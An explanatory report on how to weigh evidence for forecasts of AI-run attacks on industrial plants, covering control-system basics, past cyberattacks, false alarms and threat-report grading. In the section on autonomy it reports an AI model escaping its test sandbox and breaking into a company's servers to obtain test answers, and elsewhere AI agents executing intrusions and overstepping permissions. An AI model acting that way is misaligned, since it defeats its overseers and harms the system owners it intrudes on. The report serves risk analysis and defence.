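# Evidence standards for forecasts of autonomous AI attacks on physical and industrial systems

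## What is being claimed, and what evidence can show

In an autonomous AI attack on a physical system, an AI program carries out most of the steps by itself and interferes with machinery, such as a waterworks' pumps, a power grid's switches, a production line or a robot. The programs at issue are mostly AI agents, which are large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) connected to software that lets them run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. Security companies, government agencies and university researchers have published warnings about such attacks. Some warnings rest on investigations of real break-ins, others on laboratory tests or expert judgement alone.

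Two public statements from 2026 appear to contradict each other. In May, Dragos, an American company that investigates intrusions into industrial networks, published *AI in the Breach*, a report on a break-in at a Mexican water utility by someone who used commercial AI models. The report described fear and hype about autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure, but said that level of capability is "not currently observed in adversary activity". Three months later, five American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory about AI-generated scripts for breaking into industrial controllers. The advisory said, "This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat."

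Dragos said it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure by itself. The agencies reported that unidentified people were using AI to write scripts, looking for poorly protected controllers and practising on them. They described the harms, from lost production to injured staff, only as things that could happen. The two statements are compatible and were probably both true at the same time, so the agencies did not refute Dragos, and the difference between the statements does not show that the situation changed over the summer.

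Press coverage makes the confusion worse. The agencies described reconnaissance and capability development. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* described the hackers in its headline as trying to "hit" American infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", although the agencies had given no count of affected sites. Readers need a rough idea of how a plant works to see how much the headline differs from the advisory.

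### How a plant runs, and why access is not yet an effect

At a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a storage tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, repeatedly reads the measurement, compares it with a target called the setpoint, and switches the pump on or off. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, describes this cycle as input, computation and output. The physical process closes the loop, because the pump changes the water level and the new level becomes the next input.

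Operators watch the process from a control room, on screens that show what the controllers report, and can use the same screens to change a setpoint or start a pump. Engineers load new programs into the PLC from a separate computer called the engineering workstation. Hazardous processes also have a safety system, a second set of sensors and controllers that shuts the process down (a "trip") when a value crosses a fixed limit. Relief valves and similar mechanical devices provide a further backup that no network message can alter. The electronic safety system is more exposed, and the Siemens models that the NSA and its partners say attackers are targeting include controllers built for safety functions.

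These computers form an industrial control system (ICS), which is part of the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. The utility also has ordinary information technology (IT), such as email, billing and staff laptops. The two networks need some connection because office staff use production figures. Good practice is to separate them with either a buffer zone, containing servers that both sides can reach, or a gateway that only passes data out of the OT network. The agencies recommend both measures. They also warn about PLCs that anyone can reach from the internet, sometimes without the owner's knowledge because an outside contractor set up remote access.

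An intruder who reads a utility's email has reached a computer but has not affected the water. Even an intruder who reaches the PLC still faces several problems. The same pump command may be a named symbol on one make of controller and a numbered register on another. The intruder may write a value that the process doesn't use, or the control program may overwrite the value on its next cycle. Even if the value remains in place, the tank may take hours to respond, and an operator or the safety system may intervene. In 62 of the 240 runs measured by Zhou and colleagues, the AI agent wrote to a variable that the process used but failed to hold the process in the harmful state.

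That result bears on a disagreement about the August advisory. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems. Proctor called the reported activity "the first half of an effects operation" and added that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. If he is right, reconnaissance is a good predictor of later disruption. The 62 failed runs suggest that the second half is not always easy, at least for an agent that starts without knowledge of the particular plant. But an unsophisticated intruder can stop a controller from working without understanding the plant.

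Interference can also target what people see. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* describes a hypothetical case in which a compromised engineering workstation changes a controller setting while the operator's display still shows a normal process. Parts of this have already happened, with no reported role for AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, American agencies said in April 2026 that Iran-affiliated intruders had altered controller project files and the data on operator screens.

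Robots have most of the same parts. A robot arm or a warehouse vehicle has sensors, a controller that runs a fast loop, motors in place of pumps, and usually an emergency stop that works independently of the main program. As with a plant, an attacker who gets into a robot's computer still has to get the robot to do harm. But a plant runs one process that its designers knew in advance, whereas a mobile robot moves among people in surroundings that nobody specified. Some recent robots use a language model to choose actions based on spoken instructions and camera images, so an attacker might be able to manipulate them with a spoken sentence or a printed sign, without network access. The harm from one hijacked robot is limited to the people near it, though, while a single water works may serve a whole city.

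### Splitting the claim

The claim "AI will attack critical infrastructure" combines three questions about what the AI does, how far into the plant the attack gets, and what happens as a result. An incident can score high on one and have low or unknown scores on the others.

The loosest claim about the AI's role is that an attack is AI-assisted, meaning that people carry it out and use AI for parts of it, such as writing a script. The August advisory is about this kind of attack. In an AI-executed attack, a person sets the hostile goal and an agent chooses and performs most of the steps. In an AI-initiated attack, an agent attacks a target that no person told it to attack.

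The word "autonomous" is used both for executing an attack without human help and for initiating one. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* relays an announcement by Google's threat researchers that the era of autonomous attacks has arrived. The tools they describe need a person to supply a target and an objective. The owner of one tool decided to attack French websites, and the tool then developed and deployed its exploits without anyone's approval. The same article also recounts a case in which an AI initiated the attack. In July 2026 an AI model under test at OpenAI escaped its isolated environment and, without a person having picked the target, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to its test. That attack did not involve physical machinery.

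Even careful companies use "autonomous" loosely. The download page for Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* advertises an AI that "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted" industrial control systems, yet Dragos also said it had not observed autonomous disruption in the same intrusion. The two descriptions are consistent if "autonomously" refers to a few choices within an operation that a person started and steered. Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, used a stricter sense. He said that none of the incidents his team had analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis. His team tracks extortion, which mostly affects office systems, so his finding is better evidence about cybercrime than about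 attacks on industrial plants.

The depth of an intrusion runs from the office network through the OT network and the controller to the process itself. News reports tend to name the victim but leave out the depth. In late November the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about ready-made toolkits in which AI agents automate stages of an intrusion. The agency said it had responded to numerous incidents, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. That description would cover a break-in at a power company's payroll department, so it doesn't show how deep the intrusions went. The agency also didn't say how many incidents there were, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026),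 an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, makes the depth clear by distinguishing a compromise of IT systems from an attempted breach of OT.

The mildest effect of an attack is access, where an intruder can see or use a system. Next is manipulation, where the intruder changes settings, programs or displays, and then disruption, where the process stops or misbehaves until someone restores it. The most severe is lasting damage, such as broken equipment or injured people. The severity of the effect does not always match how far the intruder gets into the network. An intruder who never leaves the office network may still halt production, because managers shut the plant down as a precaution.

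Physical damage from a cyberattack does not establish what role an AI played in it. In October 2026 a cyberattack hit more than 700 businesses in France, shut down refrigeration, spoiled food and started fires. According to Ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, an Israeli report from December, investigators found possible links between the attackers' tools and servers running the AI model Claude, but nobody has shown that the model took part in the attack itself. Counting this as an AI attack on physical systems therefore requires a guess about the AI's role.

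| Statement | AI's role | Depth | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos on what it has not observed | executed or initiated | process | disruption |
| Dragos on its download page | some choices by AI within a human operation | edge of the OT network | attempted access |
| NSA and partners, August | assisted | controller | access and some writing of values; disruption as a possibility |
| SlashGear on Google's warning | executed | websites and company systems | access and theft of data |
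| CISA, November | stages executed by AI | not given | intrusions, consequences not given |
| Ynet on the French attack | unproven | process | lasting damage |

The August entry is the hardest to classify. The agencies say attackers are writing to controller memory, "potentially" as preparation, yet elsewhere they describe the writes that would cause disruption as still to come. The activity had reached controllers, but it is not clear from the agencies' account whether any of the writes affected a running process.

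### Attacks and accidents

AI can also disrupt a plant without an attacker, because some of the systems that companies install to tune industrial processes can change settings themselves. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Of the deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents did not know whether another 26% could.

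Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, worries that an attacker who takes over that path could send a setpoint beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or make a change too fast for the process to absorb, causing a trip. A mistake by the AI would do the same, and an investigator may struggle to tell it from an attack. The AI platform, the cloud host and the equipment vendor each run part of such a setup, and the survey found that no single party documents whether the whole setup can send commands to the plant.

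Accidents and AI-initiated attacks still need to be counted separately. In an accident, an AI system with legitimate access sends a harmful command while doing its job. In an AI-initiated attack, the agent gains access that nobody gave it or interferes with a system it had no legitimate reason to touch. An agent that oversteps its permissions to finish an assigned task falls between the two. Analysts will disagree about how to classify such cases, so a tally is more useful if it gives them their own category. Some precautions help with both accidents and attacks. Hoffman recommends rejecting values outside equipment limits, capping how fast values may change, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes, and these checks work whether a bad value comes from an intruder or an error. For a forecast, however, a run of accidents shows that AI systems are controlling equipment but provides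 very little evidence about whether a person or an AI agent will attack.

### Capability, propensity, opportunity and outcome

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it and gives it the means. Propensity is how often it does something when it is free to do otherwise. Opportunity is whether an attacker or an agent encounters a reachable target and has the tools, access and time to act on it. Outcome is what then happens in the world.

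Most of the striking results of 2026 are about capability. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models moved physical equipment in an isolated laboratory belonging to the consulting firm Booz Allen. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a network route to the controller and a malicious objective. This is a sensible way to measure skill, but because the experimenters supplied both the opportunity and the hostile intent, the success rate is not evidence of how common either is outside the experiment.

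Headlines can easily make a test of ability sound like evidence of inclination. Frenos, Proctor's company, tested whether models could draw up attack plans against industrial systems. Yeni Şafak covered the study under the headline *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, in which "plot" suggests an inclination. Frenos stressed that the work did not show AI picking targets or carrying out attacks without human direction, and that the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the models did not have.

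How much each ingredient matters depends on the claim. For "people will use AI to help them attack plants", the AI needs to be capable of only some steps, and people supply the intent. The claim then depends on opportunity, chiefly the number of exposed controllers, and on whether the model refuses to help. "AI will carry out attacks on command" requires an AI that can complete every step, including the difficult last one from controller to physical process, as well as a person with a motive and a model that complies. "AI agents will attack plants unprompted" depends on the agents' own propensity to attack in conditions like those of real use. Even a perfect score on a capability test is almost no evidence of that propensity. "AI has already disrupted a plant" is a claim about an outcome, so it requires a record of the event and proof of the AI's part in it. Laboratory results cannot substitute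 for either.

For attacks that nobody ordered, a rough formula shows how the parts combine:

expected attacks that succeed = opportunities × propensity × success rate

In a hypothetical case where agents have access to a controller 100,000 times a year, try to misuse it once in every 10,000 of those times, and succeed in 30% of their attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is three a year. Reducing any factor tenfold reduces the total tenfold. Researchers have measured the success rate far more often than the other two factors, though it matters least if agents hardly ever try. The factors are also not independent, because operators will probably give more capable systems more access, so greater capability can also mean more opportunities for misuse.

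### How far a piece of evidence should move a forecast

The advisory from the NSA and its partners ends with a loose forecast that known weaknesses and AI-assisted development together create "a high-probability attack scenario" for badly protected controllers. The forecast gives no numerical probability, time period or definite effect, so no later event could show it to be wrong. That is fine for advice to plant owners, but weighing evidence for a forecast requires a specific claim. Suppose the claim is that an AI-executed attack will interrupt a public water supply within the next twelve months.

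A piece of evidence bears on that claim through its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new degree of belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior is what a forecaster believed before seeing the evidence. A reasonable starting point is the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened so far.

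Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that a forecaster gives the claim a 5% probability, which is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Investigators then publish logs from a real utility showing that an agent, on a criminal's orders, got from the office network to a controller and changed a live value. The forecaster judges that such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The ratio of those chances is 3, so the odds triple to about 0.158 and the probability rises to about 14%. If the news had been only that attackers were writing scanning scripts with AI, the forecaster would have given it a 96% chance of appearing if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. That ratio is 1.2, which would have raised the probability to only about 6%.

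The second report moves the forecast so little because the forecaster expected it either way. Programmers everywhere use AI to write code, and attackers are programmers, so AI-written attack scripts would appear whether AI-run sabotage was imminent or never going to happen. The report may be accurate, and urgent for an owner whose controllers are exposed to the open internet, yet still shift this forecast by less than one percentage point. The strength of evidence depends on the claim being assessed, and the same report is close to decisive evidence that attackers use AI to develop tools for industrial controllers.

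Ratios can be multiplied only when each new piece of evidence adds something the earlier ones did not contain. Two independent findings with a ratio of 3 would take the forecaster from 5% to about 32%. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water industry's information-sharing body, describes AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous". The notice names the company's own article as its source, so it is not independent support for the May statement, and it has a ratio of about 1 for a reader who already knows the original.

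The absence of a report is also evidence, with a ratio below 1, and its weight depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack. In the SANS survey that Help Net Security describes, only 18% of respondents were very confident that their industrial security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, so an intruder who gained access without disrupting anything could go undetected for a long time. Residents would notice if the water stopped, but they would not know from that whether an AI had caused it. In the Mexican case, the AI's role came to light because researchers recovered the intruder's materials, more than 350 items of which Dragos analysed. Investigators cannot count on recovering such materials in other cases.

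Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the water-supply claim is true, there is a 60% chance that at least one smaller attack of the same kind has already happened, and that if it is false, there have been none. If investigators catch every such attack, the absence of any reports has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowers the forecast from 5% to about 2%. If they catch only half, the ratio is 0.7 and the forecast falls to about 3.6%.

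## The record of physical cyberattacks without AI, and its false alarms

A forecast of AI-run sabotage needs a base rate, and the obvious source is the short record of physical cyberattacks carried out without AI. Since about 2009, intruders have wrecked centrifuges, cut off electricity and heating, and stopped a turbine. In the same years, officials and journalists announced several other attacks that investigators later traced to a different cause or could not confirm.

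### The two stages of an industrial attack

"Kill chain" is a military term for the steps between finding a target and hitting it. Analysts at the arms company Lockheed Martin adapted the idea to office networks in 2011. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) extended it to industrial plants by adding a second stage.

In the first stage, the intruder researches the target, prepares a tool or chooses a way in, breaks in, sets up a channel for commands, explores the network and copies documents. Many intruders stop there, because spying is often worth more to them than sabotage. In the second stage, the attacker uses the stolen information to develop an attack for that plant, tests it on similar equipment, and delivers it. Most attackers develop the attack on their own machines, where the plant's defenders cannot see it. A long time may pass between the stages.

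In the model, an intruder can skip the first stage if a controller is open to the internet. An intruder who is still exploring can also cause a physical effect by accident, because scanning an industrial network can make communication cards fail. The difficulty of the second stage depends on the attacker's goal. Assante and Lee rate simple disruption as much easier than making the process behave in a chosen way. Predictable physical destruction requires the attacker to understand the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the safety system.

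### Attacks built for one plant

Stuxnet went through every step. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin at a steady speed to separate isotopes. Engineers at the security company Symantec who analyzed the program after its discovery in 2010 found that it looked for Siemens controllers attached to motor drives running in a particular frequency range, then pushed the motors from their normal 1,064 hertz up to 1,410 and later down to 2. The German control engineer Ralph Langner described an older version that closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges while it replayed recorded normal readings to the control room. Stuxnet's developers knew the plant's layout and the mechanical limits of its machines. The New York Times reported that they had rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type.

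Stuxnet's physical effect is less well established than its code. International inspectors saw Iran remove unusual numbers of centrifuges around the start of 2010, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated the loss at about 1,000. Iran's president said later that year that software had caused problems in a limited number of machines. Press reports attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally admitted it.

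In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malware that targeted the plant's safety system. The attackers had worked out the proprietary protocol of its Triconex safety controllers and tried to load their own code into them. Twice, in June and August, the controllers tripped and brought equipment to a safe stop. These two shutdowns are the attack's only known effects. The security company FireEye described the malware that December and inferred that the attackers wanted the ability to cause physical damage, which is plausible because few people would disable a safety system for any other reason. An American indictment unsealed in 2022 charged an employee of a Russian government institute and recorded both emergency shutdowns.

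### Power and heat in Ukraine

The attackers who cut power in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 needed to know how to run a control room. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, intruders hit three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Several people opened the breakers remotely, using the companies' own remote-access and control software. The companies believed the intruders had obtained valid passwords before the attack.

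*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the SANS Institute, concluded that the intruders could have been inside the power companies' networks for six months or more before the attack. At one company they disconnected 30 substations for three hours. They also corrupted the firmware of communication devices, scheduled shutdowns of backup power supplies, and in one case flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages. Power came back within hours, but two months later the companies were still operating under constraints.

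CISA's account of the attack on the Ukrainian power grid is based on interviews at six organisations, because the American team could not independently review the technical evidence. At three of the six, intruders got in but did not affect operations. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* also expressed high confidence that the attack was deliberate, but it drew partly on statements by the same companies, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

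Early coverage blamed BlackEnergy, malware that all three companies had found on their networks. E-ISAC and SANS concluded that neither BlackEnergy nor the disk-erasing program KillDisk had the functions needed to cause the outage. The attackers caused it themselves by operating the control system. An investigator who finds an AI tool on a victim's network will be similarly tempted to treat it as the cause.

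Lee and Assante, who wrote this analysis with a colleague, rated the outage's impact as low for the national power system and probably critical for the companies. They also concluded that the attack had completed both stages of the kill chain. They had published the kill chain model only months before, so the match is weak evidence that the model is right.

A year later, the attackers used an automated attack, which took more engineering than the manual one and caused a shorter outage. At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a substation of the transmission company Ukrenergo lost power (Slowik, 2018). Staff switched to manual operation and began restoring supply in 30 minutes. The security companies ESET and Dragos analysed software that could send breaker commands in the grid's own protocols without a human operator. Its link to the outage took time to establish, and the preface of E-ISAC and SANS's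 *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), dated August 2017, still calls it malware "reportedly used" in the attack. In 2019, Dragos argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays so that restoring power would damage equipment, but that this failed because of mistakes in their code.

In January 2024, in freezing weather, attackers interrupted heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv for almost two days. Dragos reported the case that July, with details from Ukraine's security service, and named the malware FrostyGoop. It sends ordinary commands in Modbus, an old industrial protocol that does not check who is sending them. The commands caused the heating controllers to report wrong measurements, and the system pumped cold water to the buildings. The attackers had probably got in through a router about nine months earlier. The attack required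 little knowledge of the physical process compared with Stuxnet, only a working idea of what the controllers measured and which values they would accept.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025 attackers struck wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer in Poland. This is the best-documented recent case, and the official account changed during the investigation. The Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), released on 15 January, reported "no blackout or other negative consequences".

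CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report* two weeks later. The attackers had logged in to substation equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms with default passwords, then loaded corrupted firmware or deleted system files. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. Suspicious activity at the larger heat and power plant went back to March. The attackers eventually launched a program to erase the plant's computers, and security software stopped it on more than 100 machines.

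CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, was the first public report of the attack on the second plant, which heats about 50,000 residents. The attackers moved from a wind farm's firewall to a cellular router there, which gave them access to a private mobile network run by the grid operator. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. They explored the plant's systems from 18 to 25 December. On 29 December, according to plant staff, the attackers switched Siemens controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password.

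A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. Staff began resetting the controllers and reloading saved programs at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruder was still connected. No customer lost heat or power. CERT Polska calls the outage short-term but does not give its length.

An attacker can put a controller into stop mode without understanding turbines, which fits Assante and Lee's ranking of difficulty. The attackers' preparation also had gaps. They never got past the plant's firewall login, and they failed to reach some motor drives because they tried the wrong network port.

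The attackers used scripts for much of the destruction. CERT Polska concluded with high confidence, from the timing of the requests, that they had automated the resetting of the plant's network devices. At the wind and solar farms, the attack damaged devices in order of network address, and when one attempt failed, the attack on that part of the network stopped. An ordinary script would behave this way, so machine speed alone is poor evidence of an AI agent.

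CERT Polska did find one probable sign of language model use, in a file-erasing script at the manufacturer. Part of the code contained nonsensical comments, and its erasing method, apparently chosen for speed, was slower in practice than overwriting whole files. The script was not used in the attacks on the energy sites.

Sources disagree about how close Poland came to a blackout. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* cites a senior minister's claim that the attacks came "very close" to causing one for almost 500,000 people. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) describes a foiled plot to cut power to 500,000. But CERT Polska found that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. It also reported that the larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, which is probably the source of the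 blackout figure.

Investigators also disagreed about the culprit. CERT Polska matched the attackers' servers to a group known as Dragonfly, which the FBI associates with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). ESET judged from the malware that Sandworm, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, was probably responsible, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSB-TV. The European Union and Britain blamed the FSB in July 2026. A reader can accept the account of what happened to the turbine while staying unsure who was responsible.

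### Exposed controllers and default passwords

Other intruders have reached controllers with hardly any preparation. Hammer, a blogger who compiled the American agencies' documents on water and energy incidents, describes one case from November 2023, when the screen of a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed "You have been hacked." The controller was on the open internet with its factory password, which CISA says is widely reported to be 1111. Operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. CISA and its partners counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems, and attributed the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

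In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers guessed the password of a control screen that a contractor ran, and a water tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes. The US Treasury documented the case, and the security company Mandiant linked the group responsible to Sandworm.

Both groups had ties to a state, so they may have been capable of more than these "low-skill" intrusions. Still, neither intrusion required the second stage of the kill chain. A person who finds a labelled control screen can start a pump without a model of the process. The harm is also smaller and easier to reverse, because the intruder cannot predict much beyond the first command and staff can take over by hand.

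Such opportunities are common. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic security requirements. The country has about 50,000 community water systems. According to CISA and the FBI, Chinese state hackers had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for a future crisis. Yet by Hammer's reading of the record, no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid or caused contaminated water to reach an American tap.

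Lack of skill cannot explain much of that gap, at least at plants that still use the manufacturer's default password. Most people who could break in seem to have had no reason to do damage, or had reasons to wait. If so, AI that makes intrusion easier would change the risk less at a small waterworks than at a plant like Natanz, where few people knew enough to carry out an attack. But the risk could change more at the waterworks if cheap AI tools reach people who want to cause harm and until now lacked even basic skills.

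### Four false or doubtful alarms

In November 2011 a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. Within days a state intelligence centre reported that hackers had stolen passwords from a software supplier, entered the control system from a Russian internet address and switched it on and off until the pump failed. Joe Weiss, a control systems consultant, made the report public, and newspapers presented the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack on an American utility.

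The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security examined the logs and found no evidence of an intrusion. The Russian login came from Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had connected in June, during a family holiday in Russia, because the utility had asked for his help. The log showed his user name beside the Russian address, but nobody called him before the report went out. The login was also a weak explanation for the pump's failure because it came five months earlier.

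On 29 December 2016 the American government published technical traces, such as internet addresses, that it associated with Russian hackers, and asked companies to search for them. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, found a match on one laptop and reported it. The Washington Post then wrote that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid.

The utility replied the same evening that the laptop was not connected to the systems that run the grid, and the Post corrected the story. Within days the newspaper reported that officials had found no sign of a Russian operation against the utility. An employee had checked a Yahoo email account, and the laptop had connected to a listed address that innocent users also reached. Asking the utility what the laptop was connected to would have shown that the grid was not involved. It would also have helped to ask how often ordinary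 computers contact the listed address, because if they do so all the time, a match has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The reported attack at Oldsmar, Florida, more closely resembled the feared worst case. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that someone had taken remote control of a computer at the city's water treatment plant and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used in small doses, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator watched the cursor move and reversed the change. The sheriff said the public had never been in danger, because the change would have taken more than a day to reach the water supply and other safeguards were in place. Days later the FBI, CISA and other agencies issued an advisory that treated the intrusion as fact.

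Two years later Al Braithwaite, who was city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it at the keyboard. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. The case remains unproven, because Braithwaite had an interest in how people remembered the episode and the FBI's statement does not show that an employee was responsible. Someone needed to compare the remote-access records with the activity on the operator's own machine before the press conference, to see whether an outside session existed when the setting changed.

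The fourth claim concerns an explosion and fire in August 2008 that closed the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan (BTC) oil pipeline in eastern Turkey for about three weeks. Turkish officials first blamed a malfunction, while the Kurdish militant group PKK claimed to have bombed the line. In December 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that hackers had got in through surveillance camera software, shut off alarms and raised the pressure until the pipe burst. If true, this would be an earlier case of physical destruction by cyberattack than Stuxnet.

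In 2015 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported, citing internal documents, that the operator had installed the camera system only after the explosion. Lee, who had questioned the technical account from the start, considered the matter closed. Bloomberg's account lacked a check against an equipment list with installation dates, which would have shown whether the cameras the attackers supposedly used to get in were there in August 2008. Bloomberg's sources may have believed what they told its reporters, but several anonymous people repeating one internal theory count as one piece of evidence.

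Corrections took from hours, for Burlington, to two years, for Oldsmar. A count made soon after an announcement will therefore probably include events that are later removed.

### Counting the confirmed cases

The count below covers the cases above up to the end of 2025, so it leaves out the French fires and the water-system attacks of 2026. An event qualifies if an attacker deliberately used a control or safety system to change a physical process, and if a public authority or investigators with access to the evidence have said so on the record. Triton qualifies because the attackers deliberately tampered with the safety system, even if they did not intend the shutdowns. Each campaign counts once, under its worst effect, so the 2015 attacks on three Ukrainian companies are one event. The rule excludes precautionary shutdowns by operators after attacks on ordinary computers, such as the shutdown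 of the American fuel pipeline Colonial in 2021.

| Worst physical effect | Confirmed events | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment damaged | Natanz (Stuxnet), about 2009–10 | 1 |
| Public lost power or heat | Ukraine 2015; Ukraine 2016; Lviv 2024 | 3 |
| Process stopped or misbehaved, no reported loss of public supply | Saudi plant (Triton) 2017; Muleshoe 2024; Polish heat and power plant 2025 | 3 |
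| **Total with a physical effect** | | **7** |
| Controller lost, process kept running (not counted) | Aliquippa 2023 | 1 |

The seven events in the table are a minimum, because at least three more cases would pass the same rule. In 2000 a former contractor released sewage in Maroochy, Australia, by sending radio commands to pumping stations, and a court convicted him. Germany's federal cybersecurity office reported in 2014 that intruders had caused heavy damage at a steelworks, which it did not name. In 2025 Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers for opening a valve at a dam for about four hours. Three of the seven events date from 2024 and 2025, which could reflect more attacks or better reporting.

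Some attacks never become public, because a company that recovers quickly may have no duty to disclose them and good reasons not to. Victims themselves miss others because their records are poor. Assante and Lee noted in 2015 that industrial operators had little visibility into their own networks and sparse evidence after a compromise. E&E News reported that engineers at the Saudi plant first blamed the June 2017 trip on an equipment fault, so the attackers could try again in August.

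The attack on the second Polish plant almost went unrecorded. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the company assumed they had caused the stoppage by mistake and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks that day. The recovery had wiped the logs on the Siemens controllers, and the attackers had ruined the controller they came through. Investigators took more than three months to reconstruct the route from network records and from one router whose older software kept its event log through a factory reset.

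Undercounting is probably worst for brief stoppages without public consequences, which look like everyday faults.

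## How to judge a threat report

Most of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI comes from threat reports, in which a company or agency describes hostile activity it says it has observed. Readers can rarely examine the logs or infected computers themselves, so a threat report is a form of testimony. Its reliability depends on what the company or agency could observe, how well it understood what it saw, and whether it had a reason to slant its account.

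### Observation, inference and prediction

Threat reports usually mix three kinds of statement. An observation is something the investigators recorded or recovered, such as a log entry, a file or the state of a controller. An inference is a conclusion drawn from the observations to explain them, such as who was responsible, whether an AI wrote the code, or what the attackers wanted. A prediction is about what will happen next. At Oldsmar, the changed chemical setting was an observation and the remote intruder was an inference, but the sheriff announced both as fact.

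Distinctions in a threat report tend to disappear when someone shortens it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" in a spying operation. A shorter summary on Anthropic's website changed this to 80 to 90% "of the campaign". The word "tactical" excludes choosing the victims and approving the break-ins, which people did. Anthropic also first wrote in the summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower.

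### Two standards for grading claims

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code around the start of the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The code gives each piece of information a letter for the source and a number for the claim. In *Admiralty Scale*, a version for software that security teams use to share threat data, the letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) through 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true) and 4 (doubtful) to 5 (improbable). F means that the source can't be judged and 6 means that the claim can't be, so neither is a worse grade than E or 5.

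Under the rules reproduced by ETURWG, a working group on how to represent uncertainty, analysts have to assign the letter and the number independently. A source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is accurate. The rules reserve a 6 for new information that offers no basis for comparison, and a 5 for information that contradicts earlier reports or a target's established behaviour. There is little to compare with a claim to have found the first AI attack of its kind, so 6 is often the right grade on the day of the announcement. The rule for a 5 could lead analysts to give a poor grade to the first accurate report of AI-run sabotage, because that report would also conflict with how attackers had behaved until then.

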